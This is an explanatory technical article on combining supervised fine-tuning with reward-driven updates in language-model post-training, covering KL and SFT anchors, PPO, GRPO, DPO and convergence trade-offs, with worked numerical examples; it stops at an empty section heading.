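# Mixing supervised fine-tuning with reward-driven updates: anchoring methods and their convergence trade-offs

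## What supervised fine-tuning, reward-driven updates and anchors are

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. A second phase, post-training, trains it to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training uses two kinds of signal. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses supplied by developers. In reward-driven training, which includes reinforcement learning (RL), a procedure scores responses, usually the model's own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

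Each signal has a weakness that the other partly covers. Imitation depends on good examples and tends to confine the model to what they contain. Reward gives no guidance when every attempt fails, and long training on it can move the model far from the data it learned from, which is called drift. The usual practice is to run SFT first and RL afterwards. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as standard for open models, but resource-intensive and in need of careful tuning. Hybrid methods use both signals in one run. The imitation part serves as an anchor, a term or procedure that keeps the model near known data or an earlier version of itself while reward updates move it elsewhere.

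### Policies, demonstrations and the SFT loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In RL, a policy is a rule that chooses actions with certain probabilities. A language model fits that description, so researchers write it as π(y|x). The model produces one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this view to separate two kinds of training data. On-policy data are responses that the current model has just generated, and off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as a human writer, a stronger model or an older copy of the same model.

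A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response worth imitating. SFT minimises

SFT loss = average over demonstrations (x, y) of −log π(y|x).

With natural logarithms, a demonstrated response with probability 0.5 under the policy adds 0.69 to the average, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Information about how good a response is comes only from the choice of responses for the dataset, because the loss doesn't measure quality.

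### Expected reward and the policy gradient

A reward function r(x, y) scores a response. In mathematics or programming it can be an automatic check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In training on human preferences it is usually a second model, fitted to people's judgments. RL maximises

expected reward = average of r(x, y) over prompts x and responses y sampled from π.

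The average is over the policy's own responses, so the training data change whenever the policy does. Sampling text is not differentiable, but the policy-gradient identity expresses the gradient of expected reward as the average, over sampled responses, of r(x, y) times the gradient of log π(y|x). In practice, the training program samples responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score.

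In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The policy π gives A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8. The reward r is 1 for A and 0 for B, so expected reward is 0.2. The policy computes the two probabilities from two adjustable numbers, the logits, using softmax. The gradient of expected reward with respect to A's logit is π(A) × (r(A) − expected reward) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and for B's logit it is −0.16. One gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 0.20 to about 0.256.

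Suppose instead that A is a demonstration and we take an SFT step of the same size. The gradients are 0.8 and −0.8, and the probability of A rises to about 0.553. The SFT gradient is exactly the reward gradient divided by π(A). *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version: SFT is a policy gradient with a proxy reward of 1/π(y|x) for reproducing the demonstration and zero for anything else. If A had started at probability 0.001, the reward gradient would have been about 0.001 and the SFT gradient about 1. This is the basic argument for mixing the two, since reward-driven updates barely change the probability of a good response that the model almost never produces. Mixing also requires care, because SFT pushes hardest on text to which the model gave the lowest probability.

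In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so the estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better a response did than expected. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient. In the example, raw rewards change A's logit by 0.8 when the sample is A and by 0 when it is B. With a baseline of 0.2, the changes are 0.64 and 0.04, but the average change, weighted by the probability of each sample, is 0.16 in both cases.

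### Three algorithms: PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that doing this without a safeguard often causes destructively large updates. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the batch was sampled; for a language model, each action is a token. The objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, clips the ratio to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and keeps the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.20 to 0.24, the objective no longer rewards raising it further on that batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped objective scored 0.82 on a scale where a random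 policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Without clipping or any penalty, the score was −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total, because the next round measures its ratios from the updated policy. PPO for language models therefore usually subtracts from the reward a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, in most cases the model that SFT produced. PPO also needs a second network, the value model, to estimate advantages.

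Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 16 of 64 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the same advantage applies to every token in a response. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the reference-model penalty directly in the loss, with a weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward term contributes no gradient. This is a serious limitation on hard prompts, where all 64 attempts fail, and it motivates much of the interest in adding demonstrations to GRPO.

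Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the sampling loop and the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs in which people preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, and minimise the average of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, π_ref is the reference model and β sets how strongly the method ties the policy to it. Rafailov and colleagues obtain this loss by rearranging the closed-form solution of the penalised reward objective, so the anchor is already inside it. The gradient raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. When they removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It can fall while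 the preferred response itself becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls further, and an added SFT term acts directly against that.

### KL divergence and its two directions

Most anchors amount to a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = average, over y drawn from P, of log[P(y)/Q(y)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose half of the demonstrations for a prompt are response A and half are response B, while the policy gives A probability 0.99 and B 0.01. Then KL(data‖π) is about 1.61 and KL(π‖data) is about 0.64. As the policy's probability for B goes to zero, KL(data‖π) grows without bound, while KL(π‖data) approaches only 0.69. Papers such as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*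 (2026) call KL(data‖π) the forward direction, which averages over the distribution to be imitated, and KL(π‖data) the reverse, which averages over the learner's own outputs.

SFT minimises the forward direction. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of the data inside the loss gives

SFT loss = KL(data‖π) + entropy of the data,

and the entropy does not depend on the policy, so the same policy minimises both sides. In the example the SFT loss is 2.31, which is 1.61 plus 0.69 up to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves the corresponding bound for whole sets of responses: if the data put any fixed share of their probability on a set and the policy's share goes to zero, the forward divergence goes to infinity.

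The usual RL penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), with the policy first and a reference model in place of the data. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says this penalty is meant to keep the policy within the range of responses that the reference model supports. The penalty becomes very large when the policy produces text that the reference model would almost never write, but abandoning some of the reference model's responses adds only a bounded amount. An SFT anchor instead heavily penalizes dropping a demonstrated response, but does not constrain how the policy spreads its remaining probability over responses outside the dataset.

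SFT can preserve old abilities less well than reward-driven updates, even though its forward KL objective is often called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) simulates a policy with one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. Under forward KL, the policy lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak, while reverse KL left that peak largely intact. Forward KL protects what the dataset contains, and here the dataset held only samples from the new task.

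### The hybrid objective and four ways to combine the signals

The methods that mix the two signals are mostly variations on one formula:

hybrid objective = expected reward + λ × anchor term,

which training maximises. For an SFT anchor, the anchor term is the average of log π(y|x) over demonstrations, that is, the SFT loss with its sign reversed. For a KL anchor it is −KL(π‖π_ref). The mixing weight λ multiplies the anchor, so λ = 0 leaves pure reward training and a very large λ approaches pure imitation or a frozen model. Lv and colleagues write the SFT version as expected reward minus μ × KL(demonstration policy‖π), with μ in the role of λ. Its gradient is the policy gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient. Existing methods fix the weight in advance, change it on a schedule, tie it to the policy's entropy (how spread out its probabilities are) or learn it during training.

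Lv and colleagues conclude from this shared gradient that SFT and RL can train jointly "without intrinsic conflict". The algebra is right, but the two terms can still push in opposite directions. In the two-response example, A earns the reward, but the demonstration might be B. At π(A) = 0.2, the reward gradient on A's logit is then 0.16 and the SFT gradient is −0.2. With λ = 0.5 the sum is 0.06, so training raises A's probability, but only until it reaches 0.5, where the terms cancel. If the demonstration were A, both terms would push the same way, and λ would change how fast training converges but not the policy it converges to. The effect of λ therefore depends largely on whether the demonstrations are themselves high-reward responses.

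The most direct way to combine the signals is to sum the losses, so that every update contains both terms. Jiang and colleagues list methods that add a weighted SFT loss to GRPO or to DPO. A second approach alternates between the losses, for example by using SFT on prompts where the sampled responses fail and RL elsewhere. A third places demonstrations among the sampled responses and scores them all together. If seven sampled responses fail and an eighth, correct one comes from a demonstration, the GRPO formula gives the demonstration an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so a group that would otherwise have produced no update now produces one. The fourth approach reweights demonstrations inside an SFT-style loss. One such method multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which cancels the 1/π factor. For a one-token response, this brings the SFT gradient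 of 0.8 in the example back down to 0.16.

### What "convergence" can mean

Claims that an anchor improves convergence may refer to how fast reward rises, whether training stays stable, or where it settles. A method can do better on one of these and worse on another. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO scored highest on 30 games and ACER on 18 when reward was averaged over the whole of training, which favours fast learners. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER scored highest on 28 games and PPO on 19.

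*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) separates speed from final level by fitting an S-shaped curve to reward as a function of computing power C:

reward = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting reward and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. In one pair of runs in the paper, the more efficient run leads early but levels off at a lower ceiling, and the slower one overtakes it. Anyone who compared the two only before that point would have picked the wrong method for a long run.

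Training stability can depend on details that the objective does not show, such as how the KL penalty is estimated. Computing the exact penalty over all possible responses would take too much computation, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with different estimators of the same KL(π‖π_ref) penalty. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient on average, and training was stable. When the log-ratio was placed in the loss instead, its gradient averaged to zero, so on average it did not anchor the model, and several runs became unstable. A lower-variance estimator made training collapse when it was subtracted from the reward. Training was stable when that estimator was placed in the loss, as in GRPO, even though its gradient there is biased.

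Reward doesn't fully describe the policy that training converges to, since two policies can earn the same reward and differ in everything else they do. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both the gain on the target task and the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. In their experiments on Llama and Qwen models, SFT on responses generated by the initial model could match RL's gain on the target task, but it caused a significantly larger drop in accuracy on other tasks.

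## Theory: why maximising reward moves a model away from its data

The formula for expected reward includes the policy and the reward function but not the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore influence reward training only through the model's starting point and any anchor developers add. We can calculate how far the best policy lies from the demonstrations with no anchor, with a KL anchor and with an SFT anchor. This idealised calculation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that each prompt can be optimised separately.

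Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its demonstrations. The reward is 1 for C and 0 for A and B. SFT has fit the data perfectly, so the model produces the responses in exactly these proportions and its expected reward is 0.2. Its SFT loss is 1.03 nats (units of log-probability using natural logarithms), which is the entropy of the data and the lowest loss any model can reach.

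### Reward with no anchor

Moving probability from A or B to C raises expected reward by the amount moved, and nothing in the objective offsets the gain. The optimum therefore gives C probability 1, which makes expected reward 1. The SFT loss is then infinite because the demonstrated responses A and B have probability 0.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument for language models in general. The policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or on several sequences if they tie. Any probability left on a slightly worse response lowers the expected reward, however common that response is in the data. Better exploration does not prevent this collapse, because the optimum would be the same even if the model had tried every possible sequence. The collapse also happens when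 the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a better reward function does not prevent it either.

When responses tie for the highest reward, the objective does not determine how the policy splits probability among them. If B also earned a reward of 1, every split between B and C would be optimal, including those that drop one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective. On that account, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

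### The optimum under a KL anchor

A KL anchor of weight β subtracts β × KL(π‖π_ref) from expected reward. To find the best policy, let Z be the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Writing out the logarithms turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. This form, often called an exponential tilt, is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), research on language models largely rediscovered it.

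Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, the KL penalty defines a target distribution, and training approximates it. They concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β, although β largely determines how close the posterior stays to the prior.

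In the example, the reference model is the SFT model. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies C's weight by 2.72, and its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.40. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,026. C's probability rises to 0.9998, while A's falls to about 0.0001 and B's falls lower still. The anchor keeps the probabilities of A and B above zero, but a user would need thousands of samples to see either.

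For any two responses, the optimum satisfies

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this equation to show that a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, makes the better response about 10⁴³ times more likely than one with the same initial probability. They also use it to find the β at which a rarer, better response overtakes a more common one. For A and C, this is 1/log(0.5/0.2), or about 1.09. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, they predicted that the preferred response would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

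If two responses earn the same reward, the reward term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A correct but unusual solution therefore remains as rare, relative to the usual one, as it was before training. In practice, training can reduce the variety of outputs further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, in most cases the 1 that the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept both answers in their original ratio, so the objective alone does not explain the collapse. Chance may have contributed, because training on finite samples reinforces whichever answer comes up more often.

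Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training updates make more or less likely together. When the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty weight, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. The result holds for a KL penalty and for one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. A fixed penalty therefore cannot prevent this concentration for every reward function.

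### How much the SFT loss rises

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the exponential tilt to calculate how RL changes a model that SFT has already fitted. They assume that the SFT model matches the data distribution exactly and serves as the reference model for RL, that RL reaches the optimum, that rewards are bounded, and that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution.

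Taking the negative logarithm of the tilted policy gives

−log π*(y) = −log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z.

Averaging over the demonstrations turns the left side into the SFT loss after RL, and the first term on the right into the SFT loss before it. The difference is

rise in SFT loss = log E[exp(r/β)] − E[r]/β,

where both averages run over the data, because the reference model and the data now coincide. With several prompts, the total rise is the average of this quantity over them. Jensen's inequality says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the rise cannot be negative.

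The rise in SFT loss also equals KL(data‖π*), because SFT loss differs from KL(data‖π) only by a constant and that divergence was zero before RL. The rise is zero only if the reward is constant across the demonstrated responses to each prompt, which is the condition for equality in Jensen's inequality. In the example, log Z is 8.39 and E[r]/β is 2, so the loss rises by 6.39 nats, from 1.03 to 7.42. At β = 1, it rises by 0.10 nats.

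If the SFT model already has the lowest possible loss, any change to its distribution raises the loss, whether the change comes from RL or from random noise. The formula gives the size of the rise. For small β, it is roughly the gap between the best and the average reward in the data, divided by β, plus the logarithm of the share of demonstrations that earn the best reward. Here that gives 8 − 1.61 = 6.39.

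The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model matches the demonstrations exactly before RL. Suppose the model still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but every demonstration is C. The SFT loss is 1.61 before RL, and RL with β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.0002. RL improves the fit to demonstrations that earn more reward than the model's own outputs, as long as SFT has left room for improvement.

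Niu and colleagues also prove a converse, in which SFT after RL lowers the reward. They assume that SFT moves the policy by a KL divergence between some minimum and maximum, and that every policy in that range loses reward at least in proportion to its divergence from the RL policy. This second assumption, a growth condition, comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also fails for the optimum of a KL-anchored objective, which sacrifices some reward to stay near the reference. In the example, SFT on demonstrations of C alone would move the policy from 0.9998 towards 1 and raise its reward slightly. A weaker proposition in the same paper omits the growth condition, but it only limits how much a small SFT update can increase the reward. The converse is best read as describing what happens when the demonstrations are worse than the RL policy's own responses.

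The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and CoLA, a set of 10,657 English sentences that linguists have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The reward was +1 for the right label and −1 otherwise. In one run, the model had two passes of SFT and then GRPO. Its SFT loss on test data jumped when RL began and eventually exceeded that of the base model. In the other run, GRPO came first, and the reward fell sharply once SFT started. The final model's average reward was about 0.343 (67.2% accuracy), lower than the base model's reward of about 0.385 (69.5%).

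These runs show that the two stages can interfere, but the theorem does not explain the jump in SFT loss. CoLA has one correct label per sentence, so each prompt has a single demonstration. The reward cannot vary across a single response, so the formula predicts a rise of zero. The runs must therefore have broken one of the theorem's assumptions, most obviously that the SFT model had matched its data. RL may also have raised the loss by changing how the model formatted its answers, since Niu and colleagues mention that the RL reward required a strict format and that the SFT model sometimes wrote its labels differently. The final drop of 2.3 percentage points is also small, given that it comes from a single run on one small model.

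Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and RL as one joint optimisation problem. A joint objective changes how large the policy's SFT loss is and which responses it comes from, but the trade-off remains because any policy that departs from the data to earn more reward has a higher SFT loss than a perfectly fitted model.

### The optimum under an SFT anchor

An SFT anchor of weight λ instead adds λ times the average of log π(y) over demonstrations. Adding a little probability to response y changes this objective at the rate r(y) + λ × data(y)/π(y). If the rate were higher for one response than for another, moving probability between them would improve the objective. At the optimum it must therefore be the same for every response that the policy uses. Calling the common value ν and solving for the policy gives

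π(y) = λ × data(y) / (ν − r(y)),

with ν larger than every reward in the data and set so that the probabilities sum to one. Only one value works, because every probability shrinks as ν grows.

This formula appeared in research on game-playing programs before it appeared in work on language models. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) derives it for choosing moves, with a learned prior in place of the data and estimated move values in place of rewards. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the solution equalises value plus an exploration bonus across all moves, and finds the constant numerically with Newton's method. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same form for language models under a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), which is an SFT anchor with the reference model's outputs as demonstrations. They add that GRPO may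 have estimated this direction of the penalty by accident.

Multiplying both sides by ν − r(y) and summing over responses shows that ν equals λ plus the policy's own expected reward. The optimum can therefore be written as

π(y)/data(y) = λ / (λ + expected reward − r(y)).

Under an SFT anchor with weight λ, a response whose reward equals the policy's average keeps the probability it has in the data, while responses with higher rewards become more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. If the best and worst rewards differ by R, every demonstrated response keeps at least λ/(λ + R) of its original probability. The corresponding bound for a KL anchor with weight β is exp(−R/β). With R = 1 and λ = β = 0.1, the SFT bound is 1/11 and the KL bound is about 1/22,000.

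For the example with λ = 0.1, the probabilities sum to one when 0.08/ν + 0.02/(ν − 1) = 1, which gives ν ≈ 1.022. C then has probability 0.92, A 0.049 and B 0.029, and the SFT loss rises by 1.55 nats. With the KL anchor at β = 0.1, C had probability 0.9998 and the loss rose by 6.39 nats.

The weights β and λ multiply different quantities, so equal values do not mean equal strength, and this result does not show that an SFT anchor is four times gentler. A KL anchor with β ≈ 0.26 produces the same policy as an SFT anchor with λ = 0.1, and an SFT anchor with λ ≈ 0.00023 produces the same policy as a KL anchor with β = 0.1. Such matches exist whenever the demonstrations match the reference model and there are only two reward levels, as with the pass-or-fail rewards common in mathematics and programming. Both anchors then leave relative probabilities within each reward level unchanged and shift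 probability only between the levels, so they offer the same set of policies. This supports the conclusion of GX-Chen and colleagues that the strength of a KL penalty affects variety more than its direction does.

With more than two reward levels, the anchors differ in shape. Suppose B earns 0.5 instead of 0, and we choose β so that both anchors give C the same probability.

| Anchor | A (reward 0) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward | Rise in SFT loss |
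|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β ≈ 0.189 | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.894 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| SFT, λ = 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.894 | 0.92 | 1.36 |

The SFT anchor keeps more than four times as much probability on the worst response, A, and less on the middling one. This is useful if A has merits that the reward doesn't capture, but wasteful if A is wrong.

The anchors also differ on responses that no demonstration contains. If we add such a response, D, to the example with the original rewards, the SFT anchor does not directly penalise producing it. GX-Chen and colleagues show that D still gets no probability if its reward is no higher than the best demonstrated one, because moving that probability to C gives at least as much reward and fits the data better. This changes abruptly once D's reward exceeds ν, here about 1.022. With a reward of 2, D gets a probability of 0.94 and the three demonstrated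 responses share the remaining 0.06. With the same reward under a KL anchor with β = 0.1, D would get about 0.10 if the reference model gave it a probability of one in a million. This difference matters when a learned reward mistakenly gives an undemonstrated response a very high score.

### Repeated training on selected outputs

A model can drift from its data without a reward gradient. Methods such as STaR and RAFT sample responses from a model, keep those with high rewards and run ordinary SFT on them. Repeating this process has the same effect as RL with a weakening anchor.

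*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyses a training loop in which the model produces K samples, a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward, and the next model trains on the picks. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(t × r), which gives the same model as maximising reward with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t that anchors it to the first model. Although each round only imitates the picked samples, repeating the process therefore has the same effect as maximising reward with a penalty that shrinks over time.

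In the example, C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.65, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over five rounds. Ten rounds give exactly the KL-anchored policy at β = 0.1. Smaller groups slow the process, because choosing one of K samples can multiply a response's probability by at most K. With K = 2, the first round raises C's probability only to 0.27. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the end point is the same for any K of at least 2: the first model restricted to its highest-reward responses. They also tested an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. With a classifier's score for "airplane" as the reward, ten rounds of selection moved the generator's output towards airplanes alone.

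Mixing real data into each round changes the distribution the model converges to. If α is the share of real data, then for large K the next model's distribution is α times the data distribution plus (1 − α) times the tilted version of the current model's distribution. With α = 0.5, C's probability rises to 0.30 after one round and 0.37 after two, and settles at 0.44. The SFT loss ends only 0.13 nats above its minimum.

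Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the analysis to people who disagree with one another and derive the limit for large K. Without such disagreement, it is

p(y) = α × data(y) / (1 − (1 − α) × exp(r(y))/c),

where c is the average of exp(r) under the limiting model. Rearranging shows that this is the SFT-anchor optimum, with exp(r) as the reward and λ = c × α/(1 − α), or about 1.76 in the example. Mixing demonstrations into every round of retraining therefore leads to the same kind of compromise as adding an SFT loss to the objective.

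With finite K, the proofs require a large share of real data. Zhao, Fu and Pham prove convergence to a single limit when α exceeds (K − 1)/K, which means more than 75% real data when a person chooses among four samples. Ferbach and colleagues had already bounded the drift under the same condition. Whether the process converges with less real data is an open question. In a CIFAR-10 test that used the classifier's confidence as the reward, training with two-thirds real data kept the ten classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then levelled off. Without real data, the classes became steadily less balanced.

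Real data also make the end point less sensitive to small errors in the reward. If B and C both earned exactly 1, selection without real data would end with B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. Raising C's reward even slightly would make it end with C at 1. Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that the limit without mixing is unstable in this sense. With enough real data, small changes in reward produce only small changes in the result.

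This protection has limits. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people's preferences shift towards what the model shows them. Selection alone then converges on whichever single output had an early advantage, while a large enough share of reference data leads to the same equilibrium from any starting point. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies people who deliberately choose badly. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, a limited amount of real data did not counteract their choices.

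### Why drift is not the same as harm

Reward training moves a policy away from its data, but this is not necessarily bad. If C is the only correct answer, four-fifths of the demonstrations are wrong. The KL-anchored policy at β = 0.1 then raises accuracy from 20% to 99.98%, and its SFT loss rises by 6.39 nats because it no longer reproduces the wrong answers. A stronger anchor would make the policy reproduce more of them.

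The same rise in SFT loss can also reflect a serious loss of variety. Rewards affect the optimal policy only through their differences divided by β, so rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 1 with β = 0.01 produce the same policy as before. Here all three answers are nearly equally good, but training nearly eliminates two of them for a gain in expected reward of less than 0.1. SFT loss rises by 6.39 nats in both cases, so distinguishing a correction from a loss of variety requires a separate judgment about the quality of the demonstrations and the reward.

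A close fit to the demonstrations is also not a reliable sign of a good model. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) disputes the common assumption that a model with better scores after SFT will also be better after RL. SFT can also cause harmful drift, away from the base model. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) tracked performance on unfamiliar tasks through both stages and found that RL mainly restored abilities that SFT had damaged. Holding such a model close to its SFT data would have preserved the damage. When SFT had run too long, RL could not restore the lost abilities.

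## Theory: what mixing does to the speed and end point of training

The calculations above give the policy that training reaches if it runs to completion, but not how long that takes. Reward-driven updates can be so slow at the start that a run never comes near its optimum. Demonstrations can shorten this early phase by several orders of magnitude. If an imitation term stays in the objective afterwards, it also shifts the end point, so it can help early in a run but reduce reward later.

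### The cost of sparse reward

Suppose a task needs H correct reasoning steps in a row, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A sampled response then succeeds with probability p^H, which is about one in a million for p = 0.5 and H = 20. About one in 16,000 GRPO groups of 64 samples would contain a success, and the rest would produce no update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that questions this hard are often the ones a model has most to learn from.

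A long run may not help if the model rarely succeeds. *QuestA* (2025) proves that if the chance of success is below δ on every question, a run that draws on the order of 1/δ samples in total has a constant probability of never updating the model. With exactly 1/δ samples, that probability is at least about 37%. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) attributes the difficulty of long tasks to the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient, which falls exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

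The exact gradient is also tiny, so training on reward alone would barely change the policy even if it could remove the noise by averaging over every possible response. If each reasoning step has its own pair of logits, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the correct logit at each step is p^H × (1 − p), or about 0.0000005 in the example. The SFT gradient on a correct demonstration is 1 − p, or 0.5.

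*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a similar result for a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the exact gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4). Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the same chain in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient rather than from the task.

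### Vanishing gradients when rewards barely vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general bound. For any prompt,

size of the reward gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (reward standard deviation)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the response and γ measures how sensitive the model's logits are to its parameters. The standard deviation is over the model's own responses to that prompt. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a prompt on which every likely response earns a mediocre 0.3 is as hard to learn from as one on which they all earn zero.

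The softmax causes this because it makes the reward gradient for each response's logit equal to the response's probability times its advantage. When the likely responses all earn about the same reward, their advantages are close to zero. A much better response may have a large advantage, but its probability is close to zero. In the two-response example with π(A) = 0.2, the gradient of 0.16 equaled the variance of the reward.

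Razin and colleagues show that PPO has the same problem. The Adam optimiser, which most training programs use, does not solve it, because Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch and a prompt with a tiny gradient still has a tiny share of the update.

If A starts with a probability of one in a million and training takes steps of size 1 along the exact gradient, reward training alone needs about 500,000 updates to raise that probability to 0.5, while SFT on A needs eight. Razin and colleagues prove this kind of gap for linear models with unrelated inputs and a small learning rate. In that setting, reward training takes time at least proportional to 1/STD², where STD is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while SFT takes time at most proportional to ln(1/STD).

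They also tested whether the problem persists when exploration is perfect. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact reward gradient, and chose some correct labels that the model had learned to consider very unlikely. Reward training failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas SFT quickly reached the maximum.

On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and PPO after SFT reached 0.54. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not improve on PPO's default settings. With 40% of the usual SFT steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. These tests used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small, old language models, and stronger models will fail completely on fewer prompts. The results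 support a brief SFT phase before RL, but they are not evidence for keeping the SFT loss in the objective afterwards.

### Partial demonstrations and the UFT theorem

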